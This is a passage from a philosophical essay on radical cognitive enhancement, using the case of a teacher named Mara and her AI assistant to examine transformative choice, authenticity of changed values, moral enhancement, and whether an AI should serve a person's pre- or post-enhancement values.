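Blackford makes a similar point using the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. Aspiration is growing into a known role or way of life. A medical student does not yet value everything that doctors value, but she has met doctors, has some idea of what she will become, and wants to acquire their outlook. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that they rest on a partial grasp of something she hopes to appreciate fully later. An adventure has no such target, as when a young American travels around Europe to "find herself". Blackford thinks radical enhancement can only be a risky adventure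 for now, because it is transformative and nobody has done it. If many people were radically enhanced, newcomers could find role models and mentors, and the choice could become an aspiration.

On this view, informed choice becomes easier as more people are enhanced, and the first volunteers can give the least informed consent. Blackford therefore recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate steps, with a chance to take stock after each. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about such decisions before Paul, gave similar advice about marriage, suggesting that a couple can move in together first to make the change less abrupt and easier to undo. Mara could learn something about a strong device by trying a weak or removable one. But the trial might also change her a little, so she would not be quite the same person when she took stock.

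### How well people predict their own changes

Paul (2019) says in *Reply to Symposiasts* that people can't forecast by introspection how they will respond to a transformative experience. Psychologists have tested how well people forecast their feelings about more ordinary things, and the results are mixed.

People can mispredict their own preferences even when the experience is familiar. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Among those who would get it at a time of day when people are usually hungry, 78% of the workers who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, against 56% of those who had recently eaten. Economists call this projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how closely our future tastes will match our present ones. All of these workers had been hungry before,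 so inexperience can't explain the mistake.

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some people reported how much they had changed in the past decade, and others predicted how much they would change in the next. At every age, people expected less change than those a decade older remembered. If the predictions were accurate, the two amounts would roughly match. On average, people would also pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago play now.

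The main weakness of this design is that it compares memories with forecasts, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. For personality, the researchers also compared the forecasts with a separate American study that had tested the same people twice, about ten years apart. The measured change was larger than people predicted. That comparison did not cover values, which matter more for Mara. The gap also seems to depend on culture, since Haas and Omura (2022), in *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, found it was smaller among Japanese participants than among Americans.

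A 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, cited by Villiger, counts against Paul. It found that people forecast their feelings about transformative events no worse than their feelings about familiar ones, which suggests that imagination does not fail just because an experience is new. But people may be bad at both kinds of forecast, and such studies can only cover events that people have been through. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers can also seldom produce a transformative experience on demand, except with psychedelic drugs. So the evidence on how people predict such changes remains thin, and for radical enhancement there is none.

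Mara expects that the implant won't change her ends. Projection bias and the end of history illusion would both lead her to expect this even if she were wrong. So her confidence that she will still love teaching should do little to reassure the AI.

### What the AI should do when Mara asks

Mara's consent gives the AI permission to help, since the body and the savings are hers, and it is also evidence that the implant will be good for her. Her ignorance weakens the evidence much more than the permission. Prospective parents are similarly ignorant of what they are choosing, but other people still have no right to decide for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi goes further and argues that there is a moral duty not to interfere when others choose transformative experiences to discover who they will become. The AI should not refuse to help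 just because Mara can't know what she is choosing, but it also should not assume that her consent guarantees the implant will be good for her.

Before doing anything irreversible, the AI should ask why she wants the implant. If she says she wants to teach better, it should explain that people tend to underestimate how much they will change, and ask whether she would still want the implant if she stopped caring about teaching. If she says she wants to find out what such a mind is like, her reason does not depend on predicting what she will care about afterward, so the AI has less to correct.

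The disclosure given to a woman considering an implant should also explain what other people's experience can and can't show. If a hundred people have had the implant, it can describe how they feel now, how they felt beforehand, and how similar they are to her. If nobody has, it should state that and not present a guess as a probability. In either case, it should not use her predicted delight as a selling point, since that would be the judgment of a person she has not agreed to become.

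Lyreskog and McKeown suggest that people considering such enhancements should have a wider group to help them decide, much as prospective parents have support groups. Mara's AI could put her in touch with other teachers, mathematicians and recipients of earlier devices, and could look for a removable version of the implant. If she still wants the operation after this and some time to think, the AI should find the clinic and release her savings.

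## Whether the changed values are the person's own

Suppose Mara has the operation. Six months later she spends her evenings on number theory and tells the AI that she has never felt more like herself. Her sister, who taught at the same school, says that the implant caused this and that the real Mara would be back in the classroom. If the sister is right, an AI that follows the new instructions may not be serving Mara.

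Philosophers call a value authentic when it is the person's own, but they disagree about what makes a value someone's own. Mara's love of mathematics is authentic on some accounts and not on others.

### Being true to a given self

Some writers think that each of us has a self that we find rather than make, and that we live authentically when we stay true to it. The bioethicist Carl Elliott, in a passage quoted in David DeGrazia's *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity* (2005), calls it a kind of bad faith to discard your Jewishness, or to move to the city and forget the people back on the farm. Elliott worries that making a man cleverer, or giving him a different personality, means "transforming him into a new person". *Beyond Therapy*, a 2003 report by the President's Council on Bioethics, warns that people who use biotechnology to improve themselves risk "turning into someone else".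 They would be tampering with an identity they had acquired through "natural gift cultivated by genuinely lived experiences".

By this standard, Mara's love of mathematics is not her own. She got it from a device, and it replaced a love of teaching that had grown over years in the classroom.

DeGrazia thinks that talk of a new person confuses two senses of identity. Numerical identity makes someone the same individual over time. Mara keeps it, since she has the same living body and remembers her pupils. The implant has changed her narrative identity, which is her conception of herself, including her central values, the roles she identifies with and the story she tells about her life. Destroying someone's numerical identity would amount to killing her, but people revise their narrative identity whenever they convert, emigrate or change careers, usually without doing anything wrong.

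He then asks whether some traits form a core that nobody should alter. He considers psychological style, personality, intelligence, the need for sleep, normal ageing, gender and membership of the human species. On intelligence, he points out that nobody objects when parents send children to preschool or retired people do crosswords. He sees no reason why raising intelligence genetically would violate anyone's core, since genes and surroundings both act on the brain. He admits that he doesn't know how to settle the case of ageing.

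This argument defends Mara's new reasoning powers better than her new goals. His candidates for the core do not include the things a person cares about most, though he mentions in passing that someone might count being a humanitarian as part of her core. Elliott could accept the new reasoning powers and still say that a teacher who stops caring about children has abandoned something that was hers.

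The appeal to a given self weakens over time, though. Mara acquired her identity as a teacher through lived experience, and after ten years at the institute she will have acquired her identity as a mathematician in the same way. The Council's standard therefore gives the AI a reason to distrust her new values in the first few months and a much weaker one after a decade.

### Making oneself

DeGrazia's own view appears in an earlier article, *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000). He argues that people partly decide who they become, rather than only discovering who they are, so a person can be true to herself while changing herself. In the later article, he thinks altering even a core trait is usually unobjectionable if the person autonomously consents.

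On this view Mara's reasoning ability is her own, because she wanted it and arranged to get it. It is less clear whether her new ends are her own. She knew her ends might change and accepted the risk, but she was not trying to change them. Someone who breaks a leg skiing also accepted a risk, but we wouldn't call the resulting limp her creation. Mara could still make mathematics her own by building a life around it, but she would be doing so because of desires the implant gave her.

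Huang (2015) objects that DeGrazia pays too little attention to rationality and the capacity for self-correction, and that an account of authenticity can't rest on identity or subjective preferences alone. This suggests that the AI should also check whether Mara can still criticise her love of mathematics and act on the criticism. An implant that sharpened her reasoning but stopped it from changing this one enthusiasm would leave her less able to shape herself than before.

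Erik Parens argues in *Authenticity and Ambivalence* (2005) that critics and supporters of enhancement share the ideal of authenticity but understand it differently. John Danaher, discussing Parens for IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, explains that critics are grateful for certain fixed characteristics and feel that these make them who they are. Supporters are more impressed by people's ability to create an identity through their projects. If both views have merit, the AI needs to know which of her traits Mara saw as fixed and which she saw as open to change. She saw her reasoning as something to improve. She probably saw her care for her pupils as fixed, and as her reason for improving anything else. The implant changed both, so she has grounds for calling the change in her reasoning her own and regretting the change in her care.

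### Approving of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, thinks that a desire is a person's own when she identifies with it. His view doesn't depend on any claim about which traits are given. People have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and wish that he didn't, in which case the craving moves him against his will, while another addict may be glad of his craving. *A practical approach to the ethical use of memory modulating technologies* explains that Frankfurt uses the term "wholeheartedness" for acting on preferences that one fully identifies with.

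Mara passes this test if she loves mathematics and is glad of it. She would fail it if she felt pulled to her desk every night while wishing she were marking essays, and some patients do feel estranged from themselves in this way under treatment. An AI can easily apply the test just by asking her.

But the test leaves out how she came to have the desire. If the manufacturer had secretly designed the implant to make customers love its other products and be glad that they do, those customers would be as wholehearted as Mara. The philosopher John Christman therefore adds a condition about history. In his original version, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, and free of self-deception and of influences that disable it. In his later version,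 whether the desire is her own depends on whether she would feel alienated from it now if she reflected on how she got it.

These versions may lead to opposite verdicts on Mara. She agreed to the operation knowing the risk, but if she could have watched her affection for her pupils fade, she would probably have tried to stop it. Under the original version, her new indifference is therefore suspect. Under the later version, it is her own if she can look back on how it came about without discomfort, as she apparently can.

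### When the implant changes the judge

Mara's approval of her desires may not show that they are her own, because the implant may have changed her standards of approval too. Asking whether she approves of those standards doesn't help, because the implant could have altered that opinion as well. Varelius (2019), in *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?*, gives the case of Kelly, an art director who undergoes a procedure to become more creative, clever and cheerful. She expects to remain the same old Kelly, but afterwards she wants things she never expected to want, and she is pleased with her new personality. Her husband, Larry, thinks that she approves only because the procedure changed her. The philosopher Karsten Witt says of a patient in a similar position that "there is a relevant sense in which the approval is not his own", since it did not come from the patient's rational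 deliberation.

Varelius replies that Larry himself once gave up junk food, took up jogging and yoga, and started sleeping eight hours a night. Within months he was more creative, clever and cheerful, and his personality had changed in ways he had not foreseen. He liked the result because the new routine had altered his brain. The change bypassed his reasoning, as Kelly's did, yet most people would regard his approval as his own. Larry's change was slower than Kelly's and took more effort, but Varelius argues that neither fact makes it less direct, and slow changes can be harder to notice. Kelly also knows more now than when she chose the procedure, because she has seen its effects.

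This is a good answer to Witt. If approval had to come from reasoning alone, few people's values would be their own, because upbringing, hormones and sleep all help to shape the attitudes they judge with. It does not show that the approval is good evidence that the change suits her. That depends on a ratio:

P(she approves | the new values suit her) / P(she approves | they do not)

If 90% of people approve of their new values when those values suit them and 30% approve when they don't, the ratio of the two rates is 3, and learning that Mara approves should triple the AI's odds that her new values suit her. If the implant makes everyone approve of whatever they end up wanting, the ratio is 1 and her approval is no evidence. An AI can learn something about the ratio from other recipients. Varelius allows that an enhancement might lead people to reject their new selves, and if a device sometimes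 has this effect, the approval of its satisfied users is more informative.

The comparison with Larry also assumes that nobody planned his new personality. Varelius accepts that someone's approval may not be autonomous if other people manipulated her or controlled the device. Brey describes a child whose parents engineered her to be optimistic, friendly and ambitious, and who may come to see her identity as programmed by other people. Mara's case is close to Larry's if her love of mathematics is an accident. But if the mathematics institute paid the manufacturer to produce that love, the AI has much better reason to doubt that it is her own, even though it feels the same to her.

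### Changing motives on purpose

Some philosophers want to deliberately change people's motives to make them morally better. Their critics reply that a motive from a drug is worth less than one that comes from reasons.

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that human moral psychology suits small groups with simple tools and is dangerous in a world with nuclear and biological weapons. They think it is easier to do harm than good, since anyone with a car could drive into a crowd today, but few drivers will ever get the chance to save as many lives. They also think moral education has achieved little since Confucius and Socrates compared with technology. They therefore call for research into biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, to use alongside education, but admit that these may come too late.

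John Harris supports most other kinds of enhancement but opposes biomedical moral enhancement. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he borrows a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks that a person's good conduct is a choice only if she is able to do wrong, and that "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He prefers to improve conduct through upbringing, education and general improvements in thinking. He thinks prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which reasoning can correct, and he doubts that any drug could weaken bad aversions without weakening good ones, such as our aversion to someone who tortures the people we love.

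Persson and Savulescu argue that moral enhancement would not take away people's freedom on either of two views of freedom. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine their choices, a moral enhancement leaves them free and only makes them do what they think good more often. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, their freedom prevents any enhancement from being fully effective. The second half of the argument is weak, because a treatment could greatly narrow someone's freedom without removing all of it. The first half is more convincing, since we don't think a kind woman is less free than other people because she could not bring herself to hurt a child.

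But that defence covers only treatments that help people act on what they already think good. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, describes James, a judge who grew up among racists and knows that his emotional responses still make him harsher towards African-American defendants. He can take a drug to dampen those responses. The drug removes an obstacle between his convictions and his rulings, so it is hard to see how it makes him less free. Douglas concedes that a drug that planted a powerful desire to give to charity might restrict its user's freedom, but he adds that some losses of freedom are worth accepting, as when a bystander stops someone from committing murder. Mara's implant changed her view of what was worth doing rather than helping her live up to her convictions, so James's case does not help her.

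Robert Sparrow gives a different reason for distrusting direct changes. In a passage that appears in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, he says that a reader of Tolstoy may learn reasons to be less judgmental, while a person who takes a pill "has merely caused their sentiments to alter". The difference matters because a person who has reasons can explain them, test them against new cases and drop them if they turn out to be bad, which isn't possible with an altered feeling alone. According to *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, such techniques bypass reasoning and so turn people into passive recipients, even when they have consented.

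Defenders answer that people often manage their motives without giving themselves reasons. Douglas mentions a man who keeps cheating on his partners and decides to stay away from the bar where he meets women. Therapists also treat fear of spiders through gradual exposure, which need not correct any false belief about spiders. Others suggest combining drugs with moral learning, for instance by reading Tolstoy while taking a pill that helps the reader learn from him. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* takes up the idea of a drug that assists moral learning without determining its outcome. Persson and Savulescu (2016) later replied to Harris in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, arguing that effective moral enhancement depends on moral reasoning and does not replace it.

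These answers work when the person's own judgment comes first. The man who avoids the bar has already decided that cheating is wrong, so although avoiding it bypasses his reasoning, it helps him act on a conclusion he reached by reasoning. Mara never concluded that she should care less about children. If her enhanced self now finds good reasons for her new priorities, she will own them as Tolstoy's reader owns his. But the AI should ask for those reasons and not accept her feeling that the priorities are hers instead.

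The people who direct such changes can also have terrible values. Douglas gives the example of Himmler, who would have counted the loss of sympathy for Jews as a moral improvement. In 1969 the physiologist José Delgado published a book on controlling behaviour through electrodes in the brain, which he hoped would make people less cruel. Within months other scientists were recommending the method for putting down civil rights riots.

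### What people count as the true self

Mara's sister feels that she can tell, without a theory, which Mara is real. Psychologists have studied this feeling, and it seems to depend heavily on what the observer approves of.

In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published experiments in which people read about someone whose behavior had changed. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of them with 803 Americans, compared with 130 and 201 participants in the originals. In the first study each participant read twelve short descriptions of changes, four for the better, four for the worse and four neutral, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. They then said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a surface self learned from society, or from neither.

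Participants attributed 68% of the good changes, 54% of the bad ones and 36% of the neutral ones to the true self. In the story about a police officer, 79% attributed a change for the better to the true self and 50% a change for the worse, but in the one about a boss the order was reversed, with 44% for the better and 59% for the worse. The overall effect was also smaller than in 2014, with partial eta squared (a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1) falling from 0.39 to 0.20.

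The second study used changes that Americans disagree about, such as an atheist becoming religious or someone who denied global warming coming to support the environment. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how much they saw the change as the person's true self emerging.

| Participants | Changes that fit liberal values | Changes that fit conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
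| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The effect was much larger here than in 2014, at 0.35 compared with 0.04. People on each side tended to think a stranger's true self was emerging when the stranger came to agree with them.

Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked the different question of whether someone who has changed is still the same person. In one of their cases, Jim loses all memory of his life before an accident but otherwise thinks and acts as he did. Across five experiments, people judged that a change in honesty, empathy or virtue did more to make someone a different person than a change in memories, preferences or desires. *The essential moral self*, a page in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, a successful one by Feldman and Wong in 2025. On these findings, strangers might see Mara's move from teaching to mathematics as an ordinary change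 of taste, but to her sister, who sees that Mara no longer cares whether children can read, it looks more like a loss of kindness.

None of these experiments can establish which values are Mara's. They show how people apply the idea of a true self, and people may apply it badly or to something that doesn't exist. Most participants were also judging strangers from a few lines of text. But the results do weaken the sister's claim that the real Mara would never have left the school, because she may mostly be reporting that she thinks Mara should not have left. The enhanced Mara's testimony has a similar weakness. *Authenticity is more than self-enhancement* cites findings that people regard their own good behaviour as more authentic than their bad behaviour. She now thinks research is the better life, so it will tend to feel like the real her.

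The same bias could affect judgments about changes that people already undergo. In *Is there room for ethics of authenticity in psilocybin research?*, Jerotic (2025) discusses a placebo-controlled study in which a single dose of the psychedelic psilocybin made healthy volunteers less neurotic and more agreeable. He asks whether such changes express a person's core or come from outside, and warns that the evidence on them should be interpreted cautiously. If Lee and Feldman's result carries over, observers will be inclined to say that the drug revealed the true self, because they like the new traits.

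In 2008, however, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin reported four studies in which young, healthy people were more reluctant to take drugs that would improve traits they thought fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than drugs that would improve traits like concentration. Douglas notes that, of nineteen traits, participants were least willing to improve empathy and kindness. This may seem to conflict with the finding that moral improvements look like the true self emerging, but people may think their true selves are already kind, so a kindness drug could only add something foreign.

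Riis and his colleagues also found that wording could remove the reluctance. When an advertisement presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became as interested in changing fundamental traits as minor ones. The maker of Mara's implant could do the same by promising to bring out the mathematician in her. She would then more readily see her new values as her own, although the device would have the same effect on her brain.

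## Serving the values a person has now

Mara's AI could apply the present-values rule at two points. Before the operation, it could use her present values to judge whether the implant is worth having. After the operation, it could keep using those earlier values to run her life, even if she objects. Someone can accept the rule for deciding whether to enhance and still reject it for governing the enhanced person.

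### Why a chooser starts from present values

Blackford finds it plausible that people can only choose by their current desires and values. He discusses an apparent alternative in a 2014 book by Ted Chu, who says that humanity's purpose is to create "cosmic beings" that will carry evolution forward without us. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt this goal unless it serves values she already has, and he doubts that the idea of a goal with authority over people regardless of their desires is coherent.

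The other option is to choose by the values one expects to have later. But Mara's predictions about her future values don't by themselves give her a reason to act. If she predicted that a year in a cult would leave her devoted to its leader, she still would not want to join. If it matters to her that her future self will be happy doing mathematics, that is because she already cares how her future self feels, and that concern is one of her present values.

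Respecting a person also seems to mean taking seriously what she cares about now. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient because she will be grateful afterwards treats her wishes as an obstacle. If later gratitude were enough, an AI could justify almost any change to Mara by making sure the change also led her to approve of it.

The rule still lets Mara take risks with her ends. Suppose that if the implant left her ends alone, she would be a better teacher and would score each year at 13 instead of 10. If it changed them, she would get the enhanced life, which she now scores at 4. With a probability p that her ends change, a year with the implant is worth

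13(1 − p) + 4p

to her present self. This is more than 10 only if p is below one third. The calculation does not use the enhanced Mara's score of 20. It does need the 4, and Paul would object that Mara can't fully know what she is scoring. But much of that low score comes from losing teaching, which she understands well.

### Judging by human standards

Agar's argument against radical enhancement starts from a view he calls species relativism. On this view, members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another, and neither species is making a mistake.

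Agar illustrates this with *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace human beings with "pod people". As Davies explains in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Agar does not think it is objectively bad to be a pod person. Pod people are satisfied, and glad to be rid of troublesome emotions. But he thinks it would be a mistake for a human being to become one, even if she knew she would afterwards have reason to be glad.

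Agar thinks radical enhancement is similar. It would change a person so much that she would be right to evaluate her experiences and achievements differently. Things that humans properly value could become worth much less to her. Since the person deciding is human, Agar says she should judge the change by human standards, a policy he calls the anthropocentric ideal. He contrasts it with an objective ideal, which rates an enhancement by how much it improves a capacity. A radically enhanced chess player would win more prize money but might lose some of the goods that come from playing chess as a human. Similarly, an enhanced Mara might raise every exam mark in her school but find a ten-year-old's first proof too trivial to enjoy.

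Agar makes a similar prediction about love. If only one partner is enhanced, she will lose enthusiasm for what the couple share, and if both are, their interests will probably diverge. Davies thinks the second prediction lacks support, since a music lover who outgrows Bach will probably still love music and could share more complex music with an equally enhanced partner. However, John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) points out that Agar relies on the precautionary principle, which favours avoiding a grave loss even when nobody knows how likely it is, so he does not need to be certain.

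The appeal to species is the weakest part of the argument. Blackford accepts that human societies share some values, such as their own survival, love of kin and some empathy for outsiders, but he thinks people differ a great deal beyond these. Many people love mathematics more than teaching, so human standards don't settle which Mara should prefer. They offer more guidance on her indifference to whether her pupils can read, which conflicts with ordinary human sympathy.

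Davies restates the argument in terms of what matters to the individual. He imagines a young radical who fears becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalists are entirely human, but she still has reason to resist becoming one. Someone who already identified strongly with the pod people, on the other hand, might lose little by joining them. This version suits Mara better, since it protects teaching simply because she cares about it.

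### Whether present values welcome change

Blackford's main reply to Agar is that a person's present values usually include some openness to having different ones. Children generally want to grow up even though they can sense that adults have other priorities, and people become parents or soldiers knowing that doing so will change what they care about. The present-values rule would forbid such changes only if people also valued keeping their current values, and he doubts that Agar's readers do.

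In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) calls his enthusiasm for radical enhancement a "conservative extension" of traditional values. He describes someone whose health and mind gradually improve. She gives up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone and write a novel. She stops talking about football in the pub and makes new friends who campaign for political prisoners. By her 170th birthday she is inventing new art forms. He argues that people already want most of this, even if they don't always say so. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or more, but 64% said it would be worth living carefully to do so, so an AI that took the first answer as their settled view would have misread them.

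But the woman in Bostrom's story keeps her affection for the people she loves and becomes more concerned about strangers. Readers can welcome all of that by their present values without welcoming a change like Mara's. A person can be open to some changes and not others, and the AI can find out which ones Mara would accept by asking her about particular changes. She might happily lose her taste for television but not her concern for her pupils. So the rule permits some radical enhancements and counts against others. This defeats Agar's general rejection of radical enhancement, but not the rule itself.

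### The reversal test

Mara's reluctance to change might also be a mistake. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cite a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability. In each group, 58 to 60% chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's.

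They propose a way to detect the bias:

1. Someone judges that raising a capacity would make things worse overall.
2. Ask her whether lowering it would make things better.
3. If she thinks that lowering it would also make things worse, she is claiming that the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
4. Ask her why. If she has no good reason, suspect status quo bias.

The test relies on the fact that a capacity can take many levels and very few of them are peaks, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one.

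Suppose Mara's sister thinks that more intelligence would make people worse off, because they would get bored and invent worse weapons. Almost nobody thinks people should become less intelligent, so she must explain why our present level is just right. She could say that evolution set it at the best level. Bostrom and Ord think this argument may work for the size of the heart relative to the body, but not for intelligence, because modern life requires far more abstract thought and food is no longer scarce. She could also say that the change would be costly or risky, or that the people who chose it would become different people.

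To deal with these replies, they add a double reversal test. Suppose a poison enters the water and will cause mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and most people would take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than they were before the poisoning unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to prevent this. But leaving the water alone has the same result as taking the therapy with no poison, so it is hard to accept the first and reject the second because of its consequences.

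The argument is much stronger for small changes than for large ones, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. If a slight increase and a slight decrease would both be bad, the best level must lie in a narrow band around the present one, which would be surprising. If only a huge increase would be bad, the best level could be almost anywhere in between. Agar, who welcomes moderate enhancement, can therefore pass the test. The argument gives Mara a good reason to want somewhat better reasoning, but little help in deciding whether to want reasoning beyond that of any mathematician who has lived.

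The test works even less well for ends. Replacing a love of teaching with a love of mathematics doesn't move a person up or down a single scale. Where there is a scale, such as how much Mara cares about her pupils, she may say that caring more would exhaust her and caring less would be a betrayal. She can also explain that her present ends come out best because she judges the alternatives by them, and a person who wants different things will usually do less of what she now wants done. The same reasoning would lead an ideally rational agent to protect its goals. Her attachment to teaching need not be a bias either. In one experiment, about 90% of students kept whichever gift they had received, a mug or a chocolate bar, and Bostrom and Ord accept that people may become attached to what they have without error.

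This defence would work equally well for a cruel person's ends, so it does not show that Mara's ends are good. Anyone who believes in a standard of value that does not depend on what people want can still ask why her present ends should happen to be the best by that standard. Blackford rejects such standards and so would not find the question compelling.

The test is useful to everyone in a middle case. People often judge one of their motives by their other motives, as when Mara wishes she were more patient. If she turned down both a treatment that would make her slightly more patient and one that would make her slightly less patient, the AI could reasonably ask why her present patience is exactly right.

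### When present values are mistaken

Even without bias, a person's values can be bad. Blackford notes that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have blocked changes that now seem beneficial, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos and of old reasons for going to war. A review of Agar's 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly asks whether an eighteenth-century Agar could justifiably have condemned today's computers.

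The computer example is easier to answer. A mathematician of that time who wanted true theorems would have had reason, by his own values, to welcome a machine that helped him find them. The taboos are harder, because some of our ancestors would have been appalled by the change however well they understood it. A defender of present values can reply that the rule still lets people learn. An AI that judges enhancements by a bigot's present values will not encourage him to take a drug that makes him kinder, but he can still meet people, lose arguments and change his mind. If he already wishes he were less prejudiced, the rule favours the drug. The rule blocks learning only when the AI keeps enforcing his old values after he has given them up.

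Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman, first published in Parfit (1973), *Later selves and moral principles*, is about this kind of enforcement. The nobleman, a young socialist in the nineteenth century, will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can't be revoked without his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think he has ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

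In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) notes that we usually think a person of sound judgment can release others from promises they made to him. If you promise never to give a smoker cigarettes, his begging doesn't release you, because addiction clouds his judgment. Odysseus's judgment is similarly clouded when he is tied to the mast and hears the Sirens sing. But a person who is thinking clearly can release others even if he told them earlier to ignore any change of mind. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to disregard any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit's young Russian nobleman makes his wife promise to stop him if he later tries to keep the land he plans to give to peasants. He is thinking clearly when he changes his mind, so she can believe she must still refuse only if she thinks the person who received her promise is gone. Parfit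 thinks she might plausibly see her husband as a later self who has replaced the young man she married, but he doesn't say she must.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that this reasoning undermines itself. If the young man and the middle-aged man are separate selves, neither can bind the other by a promise, so the young man had no right to sign away an inheritance that would belong to someone else. The middle-aged man has also kept many of his memories and character traits, so he may keep some of the right to release his wife from her promise.

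Palmer, in *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment*, thinks that dividing people into successive selves would ruin promising, because we ask for promises so that they will survive changes of character. He imagines a suicidal artist whom a rich man rescues and makes famous in return for a promise of help. Years later the patron is destitute and asks for that help. Although both men have changed enormously, the artist would be wrong to refuse. But if promises attach to whole persons, the Russian who asks for release is the same man who received the promise, so he can waive it.

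The story is also less neutral than it looks. In the 1973 version the young man asks his wife to regard her husband as a "later self", and in the 1984 version as a "corrupted later self". The philosopher Marya Schechtman has suggested other endings, which Beck discusses in *Going Narrative*. The Russian might discover that his comrades are corrupt, or that the peasants would use the wealth in ways that prolonged their own subjugation. Or he might come to see his youthful socialism as a naive response to real injustice. Because the wife agreed to refuse if he changed his mind for any reason, keeping the promise would mean refusing even if he had changed it because of something he learned. He could have protected his ideals better by asking her to refuse unless he gave reasons that his younger self would have accepted.

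### Mara's old instructions

While she was still a teacher, Mara told her AI to pay for the school library and keep her in the classroom. These instructions resemble the Russian's document, but she didn't ask the AI to ignore her if she changed her mind. They are therefore ordinary standing orders, which the person who gave them can cancel. If she had added that request, it would have had no more force than the general's.

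Beck's objection is even stronger here, because the income now comes from the mathematician's work. If the two Maras are separate selves, the teacher had no right to commit the mathematician's salary. If they are one person, she can change her mind about her own money. Either way, the AI should stop the payments when the mathematician asks. The objection also applies to Davies's young radical, who might want to make her later capitalist interests harder to satisfy, if she tries to control what her older self earns.

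The arguments for present values do not support following Mara's old instructions either. If people can choose only by their current values, then six months after the operation Mara must choose by a mathematician's values. Agar's argument gives a human being a reason not to become a pod person, but no reason to live as a human after becoming one. Since the enhanced Mara is the only Mara there is, an AI that respects what she cares about has to listen to her. These arguments support using the values Mara has before the operation to decide about the implant, and her new values afterwards.

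Her old values can still matter. If surgery leaves her confused for a week, the AI should keep following her earlier instructions until her judgment recovers. If she promised the school the money and it hired a librarian as a result, she owes the school something, just as the artist owes his patron, and the AI should remind her. If she wants to be sure that the library gets built, she can give it part of her savings before the operation, while the money is hers to give on any view of the self. The enhanced Mara may think the gift was a waste, but the AI should not try to get the money back.

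## Serving the values a person has after enhancement

Some people would use the enhanced Mara's values before the operation as well as after it. On this version of the enhanced-values rule, the AI should help Mara get the implant while she is still a teacher, because as a mathematician she will score her new life at 20 and teaching at 2.

### Why the later self might judge better

The mathematician will have to live the life the teacher chooses. Someone who doesn't care today about a toothache she will have next year still seems to have a reason to see a dentist now. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer reports Derek Parfit's complaint that subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons come from what she wants, can't explain why future reasons seem to have authority now. Shemmer thinks Parfit is only partly right, but agrees that future reasons sometimes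 count now. But a toothache will hurt whatever the person comes to value, while the mathematician's 20 will exist only because the operation changed what Mara wants.

The later self may also know more. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the better of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone who has experienced both prefers. If a fool or a pig disagrees with Socrates, he wrote, it is because they "only know their own side of the question". Mara had experienced only teaching before her enhancement, and has since experienced advanced mathematics as well.

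Bostrom applies Mill's argument to long life. He thinks a clear-headed 90-year-old can judge better than she could at 20 whether another year is worth having. Similarly, many able-bodied people say they would rather die than become paraplegic, but most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which 40.8% would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health, and another 27.8% would give up at most one month in twelve. People who answered on the patients' behalf expected them to give up much more.

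Bostrom extends the argument to thinking. In his experience, musically gifted people are at least as keen to become more musical as people with no ear for music. If further gains still appeal to people at the top of the human range, it would be odd if those gains stopped being valuable exactly where the range ends. His evidence is only his own impression, and he admits that gifted people may have become gifted because they were keen to begin with.

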